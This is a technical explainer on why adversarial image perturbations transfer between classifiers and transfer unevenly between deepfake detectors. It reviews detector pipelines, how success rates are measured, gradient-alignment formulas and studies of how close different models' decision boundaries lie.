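# Why adversarial examples transfer between models, and why they transfer less reliably between deepfake detectors

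## Adversarial examples, transfer and how a deepfake detector works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one model also fools another model that does the same task. This is a security concern because an attacker can prepare an image on their own model and then try it on a system whose workings are secret.

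A deepfake is an image or video in which AI has altered or generated a person's face, and a deepfake detector is a classifier that labels the face real or fake. Adversarial examples fool detectors too, and they transfer from one detector to another, but how often they do varies widely between pairs of detectors. The common explanation for transfer is that models for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Transfer between detectors is usually thought to be uneven because each detector prepares its input differently.

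### Terms, with a small example

The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a classifier of this kind, a logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then changed every pixel's brightness by 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, raising or lowering each one according to the sign of its weight so that every change pushed the total towards the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%.

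If the weights are w₁, w₂, … and no pixel may change by more than ε, the total can shift by at most ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). These images have 784 pixels, so if the average size of a weight is m and ε is 0.25, the largest shift is 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196m. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the shift is large because every change pushes the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its changes mostly cancel.

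The added pattern is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any one pixel. A budget of 0.25 is large, but it is acceptable here because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. Under the definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an adversarial example must still resemble a valid input to a human. Changes are easier to see in photographs of faces, and deepfake studies commonly allow a budget of around 8/255, or about 0.03, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

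The classifier's decision boundary, where it switches from one label to the other, is the set of inputs for which the total is exactly zero. This boundary is flat for the digit classifier but curved for a deep network. A deep network also has no fixed weight for each pixel, so attackers use the input gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's score changes as the pixels change.

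*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, shows two digit classifiers, both logistic regressions, that learned similar weights from different subsets of the 3s and 7s. A perturbation built from one model's weights therefore pushes the other model's total in much the same direction. The attacker makes the example on the source model, which many papers call a surrogate, and then tries it on the target model.

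An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's parameters and black-box otherwise, but definitions of "black-box" vary. Wiyatno and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker can observe only the target's outputs, whereas Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call any attack that queries the target grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers with no access to it. Most transfer experiments meet the stricter definition because the attacker works only on the source model and the target is not used until the final test.

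### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer. To test whether the examples depended on how a particular network was trained, they divided 60,000 handwritten digits into halves, trained a network on each half, and made adversarial examples on one of the networks. At the minimum size needed to fool that network, the examples produced an error rate of only 5.9% in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from a typical size of about 0.06 of the brightness range to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. An example that only just crosses the source model's boundary won't fool the target if the target's boundary is slightly further out.

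A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues looked at which mistakes models share. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If errors were spread evenly at random over the nine wrong digits, the models would agree about 11% of the time, though some agreement above that is expected because some digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks for a given task resemble the linear classifier for that task, and therefore one another. They conceded that this did not explain every shared mistake.

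Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to several kinds of model. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. At least 49% of adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, and more than 94% between logistic regressions. The perturbation budget was 0.3, roughly ten times the limit in deepfake studies. Transfer between different kinds of model was less consistent. Their neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made on other kinds of model, depending on the kind, so uneven transfer is not unique to deepfake detectors.

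These figures all come from one collection of small digit images, and every model in the experiments received the same 784 pixels. In a deepfake detector, by contrast, a video goes through a good deal of processing before any classifier receives it.

### What a face-based detector does

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, use a common division of deepfakes into four kinds. Face swapping replaces the identity of a person in a video with someone else's. Face reenactment transfers one person's expressions and movements to another person's face. Face editing alters an attribute such as age, gender or expression, and entire-face synthesis generates the face of someone who does not exist. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a collection of test videos, divides them differently, with a separate category for talking-face fakes, some of which take lip movements from an audio track.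 The kinds leave different visual traces, and Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, note that a detector trained on a narrow range may learn cues that are useless for the rest.

Most published detectors analyze a video as a set of separate still images. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) reports that the top five entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition, all did this, and that the winning team found that ideas beyond frame-by-frame detection didn't help on the public leaderboard. The usual steps are below, with details from the detector in *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Yermakov, Cech and Matas, 2025).

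1. Find the face. The software takes 32 evenly spaced frames from the video. A face detector, which is a separate program with no opinion on real or fake, locates the faces in each frame, and the software keeps the largest.
2. Crop it. The software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, uses them to bring the face into a standard position, draws a box around it, enlarges the box by a factor of 1.3 and cuts out the contents. The result is the face crop.
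3. Resize and normalise. The crop becomes a square of 256 by 256 pixels. The software then shrinks it again to the size that the network accepts and rescales the pixel values to the numerical range on which the network trained.
4. Classify each frame. A neural network turns each crop into a score for how likely the face is to be fake. The network architecture underneath is the backbone, and typical choices are Xception and EfficientNet.
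5. Combine the scores. Yermakov and colleagues take the mean of the 32 frame scores as the score for the video. A threshold then turns that score into a verdict.

Cropping to the face improves detection. *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation* (2020) cites earlier work in which a network did better on the face region than on the whole frame, and notes that this stage had received little discussion, although many face detectors were in use. The choice of face detector affects which videos can be analysed. Yermakov and colleagues lost 296 of 5,000 test videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge because their face detector failed on them. In *SynthForensics* (2026), a study of fully AI-generated videos of people, two analysis tools with different built-in face detectors searched the same collection of over a million synthetic videos. One found a face in about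 265,000 of them and the other in about 245,000. Those tools were measuring image quality and facial landmarks, not detecting deepfakes, but face detectors that differ on whether a video contains a face will also differ by some pixels on where the face's edges are.

Detectors also differ in how they are trained. Developers usually apply augmentation, random alterations to the training images that make a detector less sensitive to conditions such as blur or compression, but they choose different alterations. Yermakov and colleagues, for example, used flips, small geometric distortions, blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression.

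Preprocessing varies less between detectors than it used to, at least in research. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that detectors received inconsistently processed data, which made comparisons unfair, and published a shared pipeline with one face detector, one crop size and one set of augmentations. Yermakov and colleagues adopted its preprocessing, as did *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026), a more recent detector. Shared preprocessing helps with comparing accuracy but limits studies of transfer, because an experiment that gives every detector the same crop cannot show how different crops affect an adversarial example.

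### The two claims

Neekhara and colleagues tried to fool four detectors drawn from the three best entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They wrote that adversarial examples transfer because "different models learn similar decision boundaries and therefore have similar vulnerabilities", and they also gave a reason why transfer is harder between detectors.

They present this as the accepted view, citing earlier work, and do not measure any boundaries. Their closest thing to direct evidence is a set of heat maps showing which pixels most influenced a detector's verdict. Different detectors responded to much the same areas, including the edges of the face, the eyes, the lips and the teeth. This gives the view some support, but two models can rely on the same facial features and still place the boundary between real and fake differently.

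Zhang and colleagues' survey lists several possible explanations for transfer besides similar decision boundaries. Models may instead share features, including non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Or adversarial examples may fill dense regions of the space of possible images, so that classifiers with quite different boundaries still misclassify the same examples. If this last explanation is right, we can't infer from transfer whether the boundaries are close, which is a reason to look for direct evidence about them.

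Their reason why transfer is harder between detectors is that the stages of the pipeline differ. Neekhara and colleagues name three differences:

- Different face detectors produce different face crops.
- Different augmentation during training leaves detectors with different degrees of robustness to adversarial examples.
- Different preprocessing, meaning the resizing, cropping and normalisation before the classifier, changes the input in different ways.

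Face crops and preprocessing affect transfer by changing the adversarial example. The attacker fits a pattern to one grid of pixels, and the target's pipeline shifts or rescales that pattern before the network receives it. In principle, this could disrupt transfer even between identical networks. Augmentation instead changes the network during training, and with it the decision boundary. It therefore bears on the claim about boundaries as much as the claim about pipelines. If augmentation greatly affects transfer, detectors for the same task have learned less similar boundaries than expected.

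The pipeline claim was plausible when Neekhara and colleagues made it, and their success rates on unseen detectors did vary, from 12% to 94% in the plainest version of their attack. But as Mamede and colleagues point out, the four detectors differed in classifier architecture, face extraction, preprocessing and augmentation all at once, so the experiment could not show which difference caused the variation.

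### How studies count success

Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the target model misclassifies, but three studies of deepfake detectors each define it differently.

| Study | Inputs counted | Errors counted | Unit | Budget (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | Those the target first got right | Fake to real and real to fake | Videos | 16/255 |
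| Mamede and colleagues | Fakes the target first got right | Fake to real | Images | 8/255 |
| Serrano and colleagues | All attacked inputs | Any misclassification | Images | 9/255 |

An attack's measured success rate can change greatly depending on which inputs are counted. Suppose the target detector misses 20 of 100 fakes before any attack. An attack then flips 8 of the remaining 80, and the original 20 stay wrong. The success rate is 10% (8 of 80) if we count only the fakes the detector first got right, but 28% (28 of 100) if we count every attacked fake. This gap widens as the detector misses more fakes before the attack.

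The direction of an attack, fake to real or real to fake, matters because a perturbation can push a detector towards one answer. If a detector tends to label perturbed images "real" whatever they show, the attack success rate will be higher in a study that attacks only fakes than in one that averages over both directions. A forgery gets through when the detector labels a fake as real. Neekhara and colleagues also include the reverse because someone might want genuine footage of an embarrassing event to pass for a fake.

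Success rates for frames do not convert into success rates for videos either. Suppose a detector scores all 32 frames of a fake video at 0.9, and an attack lowers 12 of those scores to 0.1. More than a third of the frames have flipped, but the mean score is still 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still labels the video "fake" and the attack fails. A slightly stronger attack that flipped 17 frames would bring the mean below 0.5 and count as a complete success. Yan and colleagues raise the same problem for ordinary accuracy figures, some of which are per frame and others per video.

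A larger perturbation budget should generally make transfer easier, but a budget only sets the maximum change, and an attack may not use all of it. Neekhara and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, but their simplest attack stopped once it had fooled the source model, and the average change was 0.0077, about 2/255. An attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 may well alter the image more than one that stops early under a limit of 16/255.

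Many of the same papers also report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it does not require choosing a threshold.

*Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a widely used set of deepfake videos, computes AUC frame by frame so that different ways of combining frame scores do not affect the comparison. AUC on unaltered images is also a useful check on an attack success rate that counts all inputs. Before any attack, the detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained had an average AUC of 95.4% on their training dataset and 79.8% on a later version of Celeb-DF. Some of the errors counted in the success rates for Celeb-DF would therefore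 have occurred without any perturbation.

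## Mathematical conditions for transfer

Anyone who knows the weights of a linear classifier, such as the one Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s, can calculate exactly how much a perturbation will change its score. A deep network's score also changes almost linearly over a short enough distance, so the same kind of calculation gives an approximate condition for transfer between two networks. The condition depends on the size of the perturbation, the sensitivity of the target model and the angle between the two models' input gradients.

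### The gradient formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this condition in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They measure transfer by the target's loss on the adversarial example, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. For two classes, they use the model's score as the loss, with its sign set so that the loss is negative when the answer is right and positive when it is wrong. An attack succeeds when it pushes the target's loss above zero.

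Let s and g be the input gradients of the source and target models, and let ‖s‖ and ‖g‖ be their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

1. Approximate the target's loss by a straight line. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by about δ · g, which is the change in each pixel times the gradient at that pixel, added up over all pixels.
2. Find the best perturbation for the source. The attacker doesn't know g and so maximises δ · s instead. If δ may have a length of at most ε, the best choice points along s and uses the whole budget: δ = ε s/‖s‖.
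3. Apply that perturbation to the target. Its loss rises by about ε (s · g)/‖s‖, which equals **ε × cos θ × ‖g‖**, where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

The gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the source and target gradients. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the perturbation raises the target's confidence in the right answer. In a white-box attack, the source and the target are the same model, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box loss increase that the perturbation produces in the target.

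In this formula ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, whereas most deepfake studies limit the change to each pixel. The two limits are on very different scales. Changing every value in a 256 by 256 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 13.9. With a limit per pixel, the best attack on the source changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of s. The changes raise the target's loss at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign and lower it at the others. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 70% of the total size of the target's gradient, the attack has 40% of the white-box effect (70% minus 30%).

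### Why larger perturbations transfer better

Suppose a target classifies an image correctly with a margin of 2, meaning its loss must rise by 2 before the label changes. Suppose also that its gradient has a length of 8. With ε = 0.5, a transferred perturbation raises the loss by 0.5 × 8 × cos θ, or 4 cos θ. The attack succeeds only if cos θ is above 0.5, so θ must be less than 60 degrees. With ε = 1, cos θ only has to be above 0.25, so θ can be as large as 75 degrees.

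A cosine of 0.25 is far above chance. In an image of 784 pixels, a random perturbation typically has a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative, with any given gradient. Random noise would need a length of about 7 to fool the same target, and half the time it would push the loss the wrong way.

The formula also explains why examples often fail to transfer when they barely fool the source. If the source has the same margin and gradient length as the target, a perturbation of length 0.25 brings the source to its boundary. The same perturbation brings the target to its boundary only if the cosine is 1, which is unlikely unless the two models are nearly identical. This fits the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which enlarged perturbations transferred much better. Demontis and colleagues accordingly use the whole budget to make the source's mistake as confident as possible. This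 moves the example well past the source's boundary, so it can still fool the target even if some of the effect is lost in transfer.

### Tests of the three factors

Demontis and colleagues name three factors that affect transfer. Two of them, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's gradient, come from the formula. The third is the variance of the source's loss, or how much the loss at a given image changes when the source trains on a different sample of the same kind of data. An attacker searches for a peak in the source's loss, so if the peaks move with the training sample, a target trained on other data probably has no peak in the same place.

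They tested all three on images of 8s and 9s, training the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeating the experiment ten times. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex model and a simpler one, which they penalised more heavily for fitting fine detail.

- *Target gradient size.* Within each algorithm, the simpler target had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attack better. Gradient size was no guide between algorithms: a complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.
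- *Gradient alignment.* Pairs with a higher cosine kept more of the white-box effect, and the correlation was statistically significant.
- *Variance of the source's loss.* The simpler sources had lower variance and produced examples that transferred better on average, even when they learned from only a fifth of the data.

The same patterns appeared in a test on Android malware. The classifiers received 5,000 yes-or-no features of each app. The attack could add up to 30 features but not remove any, so that the malware would still work.

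The face experiment is much less relevant to deepfakes than it sounds, because it tested poisoning, in which an attacker inserts altered images into the training data, rather than adversarial examples shown to a finished model. The complexity of the source model made no significant difference to transfer (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75), which the researchers attributed to small training sets. When they poisoned digit classifiers, higher variance even improved transfer from one family of source models. Their evidence on adversarial examples therefore comes from digits and malware, and the neural networks in those tests had only two hidden layers.

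Work on larger networks gives some support to the idea about variance. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, examined an image whose perturbation failed to transfer and found that the perturbed image sat on a sharp peak in the source's loss that the target did not share. They briefly retrained the source to imitate another network's outputs. The average length of the source's gradient on unaltered photographs fell from 0.056 to 0.032, and its adversarial examples transferred better. The retraining also made the source more like the other network, so smoothness may not explain the whole gain.

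Attacks from a smoother source don't always transfer better. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared ordinary sources with sources that had undergone adversarial training, which tends to smooth a model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the adversarially trained source fooled four unseen targets 76% of the time on average, and the ordinary one 44%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, an ordinary source did better, succeeding 84% of the time, compared with 29% and 25% for two adversarially trained sources. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that adversarial training makes the perturbation more stable by smoothing the model, but can also lower the cosine in the formula by turning the model's gradients away from those of other models.

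### Shifting images towards the other class

The formula does not explain why two models' gradients should align. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for an explanation in the data. They perturbed inputs without using a source model, by shifting each one towards the wrong class along the difference between the two classes' average images.

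Their theorem covers any classifier of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b. Here φ turns the pixels into features, w holds a weight for each feature and b is a constant. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer, and in a linear model it simply returns the pixels. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The weights w point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. The cosine between them, Δ, must be much larger than the classifier's error rate.
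- The features preserve the shift. When an image moves towards the other class's average in pixels, its features must move mainly towards the other class's average too.

Tramèr and colleagues make the second assumption exact by splitting the change in features into α times half the difference between the class averages and β times a perpendicular vector of the same length. An α of 1 in the direction of the wrong class moves a typical input from its own class's average to the midpoint between the two averages, which is roughly where an accurate classifier puts its boundary. The theorem requires the average of α in that direction to be at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × the average of |β|, where the extra term allows for perpendicular movement that might cancel the attack.

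If both assumptions hold, the shifted inputs fool the classifier "with non-zero probability". This conclusion is weak because it doesn't specify a success rate. The proof also incorrectly uses 1 − Δ as the largest possible cosine between w and the perpendicular vector. The correct limit is √(1 − Δ²), which is larger. For a Δ of 0.51, the multiplier on |β| should be about 1.69 instead of 0.96, so the true condition is stricter than the published one.

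Tramèr and colleagues ran an experiment that does not depend on the proof. They trained four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s and gave each one the same shifted digits.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Met the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
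| Deep neural network, fully connected (DNN) | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The linear model and the DNN did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, on digits that people can still read. Changing the digits along one direction lowered the accuracy of four quite different models, which is good evidence that transfer can come from the task itself. However, the CNN was the most robust of the four, and it is the closest to the networks in deepfake detectors. The perturbation was also large, with a length of 4. This is equivalent to changing each pixel by about 0.14, more than four times the usual budget of 8/255 in deepfake studies.

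The method also worked on malware, even though an "average app" has no obvious meaning. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a DNN.

### Accurate, fragile models without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which adversarial examples do not transfer between two models, even though both models are accurate on the same task and each is vulnerable to its own adversarial examples.

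One experiment began with a linear model and a quadratic model that distinguished images of 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing pixels to take negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. This is an XOR pattern, named after the logical operation that tests whether two inputs differ.

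The linear model can't use the pattern because neither pixel's sign identifies the class on its own. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient-based perturbation fooled the linear model, while changing the sign of one of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic model. (The paper describes flipping both, but that would leave the product unchanged.) Neither perturbation transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both models.

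If the two central pixels have values a and b, the gradient of their product is b at the first pixel and a at the second. The quadratic model's gradient is therefore concentrated on those two pixels, which have almost no weight in the linear model, so the cosine between the two models' gradients should be close to zero.

The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves like it, but it still disproves the general rule that adversarial examples transfer between models trained for the same task. Two deepfake detectors can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fooled by the same ones. Whether the examples transfer depends on which patterns the detectors have learned.

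### Bounds that allow for curvature

The gradient formula treats the loss as a straight line. A standard way to allow for curvature is to assume that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. A small β means a smooth model, and a linear model has a β of 0. The true loss after a perturbation of length ε then differs from the straight-line estimate by at most βε²/2.

This changes the worked example considerably. The table uses the same margin of 2 and gradient length of 8, and adds a β of 4.

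| ε | Cosine needed, by the linear formula | Largest error in the loss | Transfer impossible below | Transfer certain above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the perturbation budget ε quadruples the possible error. At ε = 1, an attack with any cosine between 0 and 0.5 could succeed or fail, depending on the curvature of the loss.

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, used this kind of argument to prove lower and upper limits on the probability that an attack fools both models. Their upper limit is:

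(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model gives to a wrong label, B is the maximum length of either model's gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input. The limit applies only when ε is small enough to keep the denominator above zero, and it falls as the models become smoother or their gradients less aligned.

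Alignment has little effect on this limit. If both average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5, the probability of transfer is at most 11.2% when the gradients are perpendicular everywhere and 13.3% when the models are identical. Transfer between identical models is the same as white-box success, so even the white-box attack mostly fails in this example. The upper limit is informative only when perturbations are so small that transfer is hardly a threat.

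The lower limit has a more serious problem because, as printed, it is never above zero, even for two identical models, so it doesn't guarantee any transfer. Yang and colleagues read it as a positive constant minus a penalty that grows as the gradients diverge, but the printed formula supports only the direction of the relationship, which is that transfer falls as the gradients diverge. Both limits also use the most extreme cosine between the gradients over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a real network.

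Yang and colleagues found that perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer. Two models can have jagged decision boundaries that run close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. The researchers trained ensembles, groups of models that combine their predictions, on CIFAR-10. When they penalised only the cosine between members' gradients, a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0.0%. When they also penalised a lack of smoothness, accuracy under the same attack was 50.5%. These figures are for the whole ensemble, so they measure transfer only indirectly. The researchers also tested transfer between members, and it remained high in GAL, an older type of ensemble that penalises only gradient similarity.

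Later theorems refine this approach but keep its main difficulty. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives each model its own smoothness and gradient size in the upper bound, instead of assuming that they match. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) splits an attack's expected failure on unknown targets into its failure on the source models and a transfer gap. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the attack's loss on the target by the sum of its loss on the source, a term for how sharply the source's loss varies nearby, and a term for the largest difference between the two models' losses. An attacker can optimize the source terms but needs the target to calculate the last term, which contains most of the information about transfer.

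### One attack against every model

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask whether there must be a single attack that fools every possible model for a task if each of those models has some weakness.

A proof shows that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with much less compute than the attacker, or a defence that withstands all attackers with much less compute than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root. Ignoring constants, an attacker with a trillion units of compute would face defenders with under a million. The attack must also pass for natural input, because defenders may flag anything suspicious.

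The proof treats the contest between attackers and defenders as a zero-sum game. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes a small number of its members. If the attackers have the advantage, their mixture is an attack that fools every defender. If the defenders have it, their mixture can be turned into a defence.

This is consistent with the XOR example, where a combined perturbation fooled both models although neither perturbation transferred alone. The theorem addresses whether some universal attack exists and does not predict that an example made on one model will fool another. It also sets no limit on how much the attacker's input can differ from an existing image. It does not determine which of the two outcomes applies to deepfake detection.

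### What a linear approximation cannot show

The gradient formula uses the slope of the loss at the unaltered image, but that slope can change greatly within the allowed perturbation. In the standard image network that Ma and colleagues used as a source, the gradient had an average length of 0.056 on unaltered photographs and 0.453 on attacked ones, although the attack changed no pixel by more than 4/255. Part of this eightfold rise comes from their loss function, which hardly changes while a model is confident. Even so, an estimate of the final loss based on the starting gradient would be far off.

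The direction of the gradient can also change during an attack. Most modern attacks take many small steps and recalculate the source's gradient at each step, so the final perturbation may not point along the first gradient. When Jiang and Chen randomly resized the image at each step, the ordinary source's average success rate on ImageNet rose by about 15 percentage points, while the adversarially trained source's fell by about 10. The models, the budget and the gradients at the unaltered images stayed the same, so the formula would have predicted no change.

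*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no clear relationship between damage to the target and the cosine at the unaltered input (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). Its authors suspect that a flawed source model distorted the damage figures, so this is weak evidence against the formula. But the transferred attacks still affected some targets whose gradients were no better aligned with the perturbations than with random noise.

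Some models have no useful gradient to align. A random forest, for example, classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes in jumps. Demontis and colleagues still found that adversarial images of digits made on other models easily fooled random forests. In one tree, a test asked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack flipped the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Adversarially trained networks have gradients that are close to zero at most pixels, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the cosine similarity between gradients over the whole image is a poor measure for these networks because it counts pixels that the model largely ignores.

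For a deepfake detector, g must be the gradient of the whole pipeline, including any cropping and resizing, with respect to the original pixels. Two detectors can therefore have different gradients even if they contain the same network. *DRIFT* (2025) relies on this effect in a defence that places different filters in front of copies of one model.

Gradient alignment does not establish that two models have similar decision boundaries, the usual explanation for transfer. Two models can have parallel gradients at an image while one model's boundary is much further away, because their margins differ. Jagged boundaries can also lie close together while the gradients are perpendicular. Finding out how close real models' boundaries are requires measuring the distance from the image to each one.

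## Measurements of how close different models' decision boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues counted how many separate directions lead from an image to an adversarial example, checked how many of those also worked on a second model, and directly measured how far apart the two models' decision boundaries were. Their models were small classifiers for digits and malware. The evidence is more mixed for larger image networks.

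### Counting adversarial directions

An attack transfers only if it changes an image in a direction that fools both models. The more directions there are that fool each model, the more likely the two models are to have some in common. Tramèr and colleagues counted orthogonal directions, which are all perpendicular to one another.

As before, g is the input gradient and ε is the perturbation's maximum length. Let γ be the increase in loss needed to change the label, and let d be the number of values in the input.

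1. By the gradient formula, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖ times the cosine of its angle with g. To reach γ, the cosine must be at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖).
2. Suppose that k orthogonal directions all meet this condition. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1. So kα² ≤ 1, and k is at most 1/α².
3. This limit is achievable. Choose k orthogonal directions that all make the same angle with g and together account for its whole length. Each cosine is then 1/√k, which is at least α as long as k is no more than 1/α².
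4. A space of d dimensions has only d orthogonal directions, so the maximum is **min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)**, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With γ = 2, ε = 1 and ‖g‖ = 8, α is 0.25 and the count is 16. Each of the 16 directions is about 75 degrees from the gradient. Doubling ε raises the count to 64, and halving it lowers the count to 4. (The paper prints α upside down, as ε‖g‖/γ. That would be 4 in this example, but a cosine can't exceed 1.)

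The formula assumes the loss rises in a straight line, so Tramèr and colleagues also tested each direction on real networks. They used digit images and perturbations of length up to 5, equivalent to changing each pixel by about 0.18. The table gives averages per image. The last two columns show how often random mixtures of the directions fooled each network.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target | Mixtures that fooled the source | Mixtures that fooled the target |
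|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about one in seven transferred between the convolutional networks, which are more like the networks in deepfake detectors. The mixtures transferred better than the individual directions, possibly because an even mixture of all the directions points along the gradient.

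Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in these counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped any pixel value that fell outside the valid range, which changes the direction of a perturbation. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 digit images, no two of the clipped perturbations were exactly perpendicular. The counts of 44.28 and 24.87 therefore include directions that partly overlap, so they are not reliable estimates of the number of independent directions.

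Paiton and colleagues searched for perpendicular adversarial directions while keeping the pixels within range. On CIFAR-10, the search found 50 directions for each of 100 images, and stopped only because they had set that limit. On digits, it found fewer than 30 for over 95% of images. The CIFAR-10 boundaries were also very close to the images. A perturbation of length 0.25 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.9% along the nearest direction and to 10.5% along the tenth nearest. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.7.

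These results support the idea that adversarial examples fill large regions around an image instead of lying in isolated pockets. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because Paiton and colleagues measured each network separately. Two networks with different architectures and ordinary training had boundaries at similar distances from the images, but those boundaries could still lie in different directions.

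### Distances between two models' boundaries

To compare two models along the same line, Tramèr and colleagues started at an image and moved in a fixed direction until each model changed its label. The distance travelled is the boundary distance for that model. The difference between the two models' distances is the inter-boundary distance, or the gap between their boundaries in that direction. They measured it in three directions:

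- *Legitimate:* towards the nearest test image of a different class.
- *Adversarial:* towards an adversarial example made on the source model.
- *Random:* towards a randomly chosen input that the source model puts in a different class.

The models compared were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a neural network. Their boundaries were nearest to the image in the adversarial direction, further away in legitimate directions and furthest in random ones. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them, even in non-adversarial directions. In the legitimate direction, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The malware classifiers showed the same pattern.

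The support vector machine was the exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this was because their version learned to separate each digit from all the rest, which changes how an attacker calculates the perturbation.

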